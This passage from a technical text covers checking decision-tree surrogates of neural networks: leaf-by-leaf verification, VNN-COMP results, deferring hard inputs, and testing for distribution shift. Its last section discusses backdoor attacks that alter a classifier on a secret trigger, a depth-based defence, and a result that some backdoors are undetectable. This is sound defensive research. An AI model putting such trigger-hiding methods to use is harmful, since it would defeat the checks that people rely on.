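However, a different list may need a different tree. In the earlier example of even numbers, one question is enough for any list if n is the largest number on it. But if all future inputs are even numbers above n, that tree will be wrong on every one. For bit strings of fixed length, a single tree can be exact on every input, but it may have to test every bit.

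κ can run to thousands of levels, so a rule list may be simpler because exceptions can go at the front. If a list is right on 99% of the 10,000 combinations, adding a rule for each of the 100 mistakes makes it right on all of them. The new rules may still not cover a patient who takes one of those combinations along with a vitamin.

### Proving agreement leaf by leaf

Formal verification can cover every input in a region, including ones that nobody has sampled. When a tree splits on single-feature thresholds, each leaf covers a box in the input space. A verifier searches each box for an input that the network labels differently from the leaf. It either finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. If it proves that none exists for every leaf, the tree agrees with the network on all inputs, whatever their distribution.

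We may not need to check the whole tree. A single query can confirm that a network keeps the lock shut whenever the alarm is on, however rarely that happens. The query covers the region where the alarm bit is 1 and all other inputs can take any value.

Most trees that copy a network with real-valued inputs will fail the full check, because the network's boundary cuts through some of their leaves. Suppose the boundary is the diagonal of the unit square. A staircase with 25 strips and 50 leaves has 99% fidelity, but the diagonal crosses every leaf, so none can pass. If we use 100 strips and give each a small square around the diagonal, every leaf outside those squares passes, which certifies 99% of the area but takes 298 leaves.

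Verifiers typically calculate bounds on the network's score. Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1, one unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the score is their sum. The score is 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2. Treating the two units separately gives a range of −4 to 4, which is too loose to prove that the score always exceeds −3. Better methods track how each unit depends on the inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates bounds for each.

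The number of cases to check can grow exponentially. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete and that GPU memory is often the practical limit. Splitting the calculation across two GPUs halved peak memory in one test but gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. Splitting only the stored weights cut memory use by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

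An annual competition measures how far these tools scale. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of its 3,373 queries, or 94%. The table shows the tool's results on six benchmarks.

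| Network's task | Input values | Parameters | Queries | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying small images (vision transformers) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
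| Classifying large images (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The taxiing benchmark is the closest to checking a tree. Its designers approximated a controller with a set of linear models, one for each region of inputs. Each query tests whether the controller's output stays within a margin of the linear model's output throughout a region. Nine of the 13 tools settled all 60 queries, and the output stayed within the margin in 59.

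The VGG-16 result is less relevant to trees than its size suggests, because its queries concern small changes to particular images, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Each leaf of a depth-eight tree that tests single pixel values restricts at most eight of the 150,528 values, so it covers a much larger region. Checking a tree leaf by leaf is therefore most realistic for small networks with few inputs. Another benchmark supports this. Its 12 queries cover the entire range of states of control systems with two to six variables, and three tools settled all of them.

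Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, but that benchmark excludes most properties known to be false, so it can't expose a tool that wrongly accepts false ones. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so rounding may give an input very close to the boundary a different label when the network actually runs.

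### Passing hard inputs to the network

If a tree labels inputs only at leaves where a verifier has certified that it matches the network, and passes all other inputs to the network, the combined system always gives the network's label. In the diagonal example, the tree would cover 99% of evenly spread inputs and the network would handle the rest.

The partially interpretable trees of Schwartz and colleagues, published in November 2026, make this choice from data instead of proofs. All three of their algorithms weigh mistakes against a price c for each input passed to the network:

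- CART-and-convert is the simple method described earlier, which chooses the deferring leaves after growing the tree.
- PI-CART takes the network's accuracy into account when choosing each question.
- PI-Branches searches for the best combination of questions and deferring leaves.

In the simplest version, a leaf defers to the network if the network's mistakes there, plus a penalty of c for each input, total less than the mistakes of the leaf's own label. Schwartz and colleagues count mistakes against true labels, but for a surrogate we can count disagreements with the network instead. The network never disagrees with itself, so a leaf defers exactly when its label disagrees with the network on more than a fraction c of its inputs. With c = 0.01, every leaf that answers agrees with the network on at least 99% of the training inputs that reach it, which is a stronger guarantee than 99% agreement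 on average.

Deferring at leaves with high disagreement still doesn't catch a rare exception inside a large leaf. If 20% of inputs reach a leaf and the tree is wrong on a region of it containing 0.05% of all inputs, the leaf disagrees with the network on only 0.25% of the inputs that reach it, so it answers. In a small leaf, three training inputs can easily agree with the network by chance. A builder could require about 300 fresh inputs without a disagreement before allowing a leaf to answer, as in the sampling calculation above. Rarely reached leaves would then defer until enough inputs had reached them.

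On 15 real datasets, accuracy fell only slightly when the tree deferred less often. The table shows average accuracy on true labels when the tree had to make a prediction for at least a given share of the training inputs.

| Method | At least 25% | At least 50% | At least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART-and-convert (Gini) | 85.4% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| PI-CART | 85.2% | 84.6% | 83.0% |
| PI-Branches | 86.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |

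These averages leave out three parity-like problems on which PI-Branches did better than the greedy methods, and the two largest datasets, where PI-Branches ran out of memory. PI-CART and PI-Branches outperformed CART-and-convert on artificial data designed so that the black box was much more accurate in some regions than in others. That advantage may not matter for surrogates, since the network's predictions always match its own labels.

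Schwartz and colleagues also prove a sharper form of their bound on how far CART-and-convert can fall behind an ideal method. If a tree is 95% faithful and no permitted tree does better, the gap is at most 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, plus any loss from choosing the deferring leaves imperfectly. This bound is hardly informative, because the tree's total error is only five points.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

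Guarantees based on sampling can fail when the inputs change. In testable learning, which Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, the learner assumes a particular distribution, such as the uniform one, and receives samples from the real one. It may reject the data as a warning that the assumption could be false. If it returns a tree, the tree must be nearly as accurate on the real distribution as the best one available. The learner must accept with high probability when the assumption is true.

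Fully checking the assumption that inputs are uniform is impractical, because for 100-bit inputs it takes on the order of 2^50 samples, or about 10^15. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* instead looks for a simple rule, such as a small tree, that outputs 1 noticeably more or less often on the real inputs than on uniform ones. The relevant rules here are those that mark where a small tree disagrees with the network, and the paper shows how to test them using queries to the network. If the rate at which each of these rules outputs 1 differs by at most 2 percentage points between real and uniform inputs, a tree that is 99% faithful on uniform inputs is at least 97% faithful on the real ones.

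The basic test needs on the order of v/ε² samples, where v is the VC dimension of the rules and ε is the smallest difference it must detect. For trees with 16 leaves over 100 features, v is at most about 140, so detecting a 1% difference takes on the order of 1.4 million samples. But if a new kind of input makes up one case in 100,000, no rule's frequency changes by more than 10^(−5), and detecting that change would take more than a trillion samples by the same formula. Testable learning can therefore protect average fidelity against a broad shift but offers little protection against rare inputs.

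Providing the warning also takes more computing time. With queries and uniform inputs, the search among influential features finds a small tree in almost polynomial time. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that queries can't provide a comparable speed-up when the learner must also test the distribution, because the task then takes as much time, up to a polynomial factor, as learning from random examples alone. If learning parities from noisy examples is as hard as researchers believe, trees with s leaves require n^Ω(log s) time. The algorithm in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* takes (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)) time, so there is little room to make it faster.

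The proof uses a testable learner to tell whether the labels in a set of random examples follow a rule or are noise. We answer the learner's queries with coin flips and keep only the examples whose labels match the coin flips for the same inputs. If the labels are noise, the remaining inputs still look uniform, so the learner must return a tree, which does no better than guessing on new examples. If the labels follow a small tree, the learner either rejects the data or returns an accurate tree. We can therefore tell the two cases apart, even though the answers to the queries contained no information. Distinguishing rules from noise is known to be about as hard as learning from examples, so the testable learner can't be much faster.

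Queries are also useful because they let the learner in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* return a decision tree, whereas earlier testable learners returned polynomials.

### Recognising an altered input

Someone may also deliberately change a tree to give a wrong answer on one rare input, called the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker chooses a classifier, then receives a random trigger and must change the classifier's output on the trigger while changing it on at most a fraction ε of inputs. A defender sees either the original classifier with a random input or the altered one with the trigger, and must decide which.

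One defence is to relearn the original classifier by training on several small samples, each unlikely to contain an altered input, and taking a majority vote on what the output should be. With unlimited computing time, some defence almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension, and otherwise none does.

A much faster defence, which involves no learning, works for trees of moderate size on uniform inputs. The defender runs the tree on the input and raises an alarm if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

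A tree with 64 leaves shows why this succeeds. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 14 or more with probability at most 2^(−14), and there are at most 64 such leaves, so it reaches one of them at most 0.4% of the time. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 13 or less in both the original and the altered tree, the two paths together test at most 26 features. Every input that matches the trigger on those features reaches the same two leaves and gets different labels from the two trees, so the trees disagree on at least one input in 67 million.

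An attacker who alters fewer inputs than that must therefore put the trigger in a deep leaf of either the original tree or the altered one. The trigger is rarely in a deep leaf of the original, because it was chosen at random after that tree was fixed. An alarm that goes off at depth 14 thus catches the altered tree at least 99.6% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. Recognising an altered input can be easier than learning the tree, because this check takes one run of the tree, while any learning algorithm would need many labelled examples.

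The defence relies on the random choice of trigger and on uniform inputs, and it doesn't extend to networks in general. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can alter a general logical circuit so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Because networks can compute such circuits, checking leaf depth can't reveal a trigger hidden in a network that the tree only describes, though it can help protect a tree that has replaced a network.
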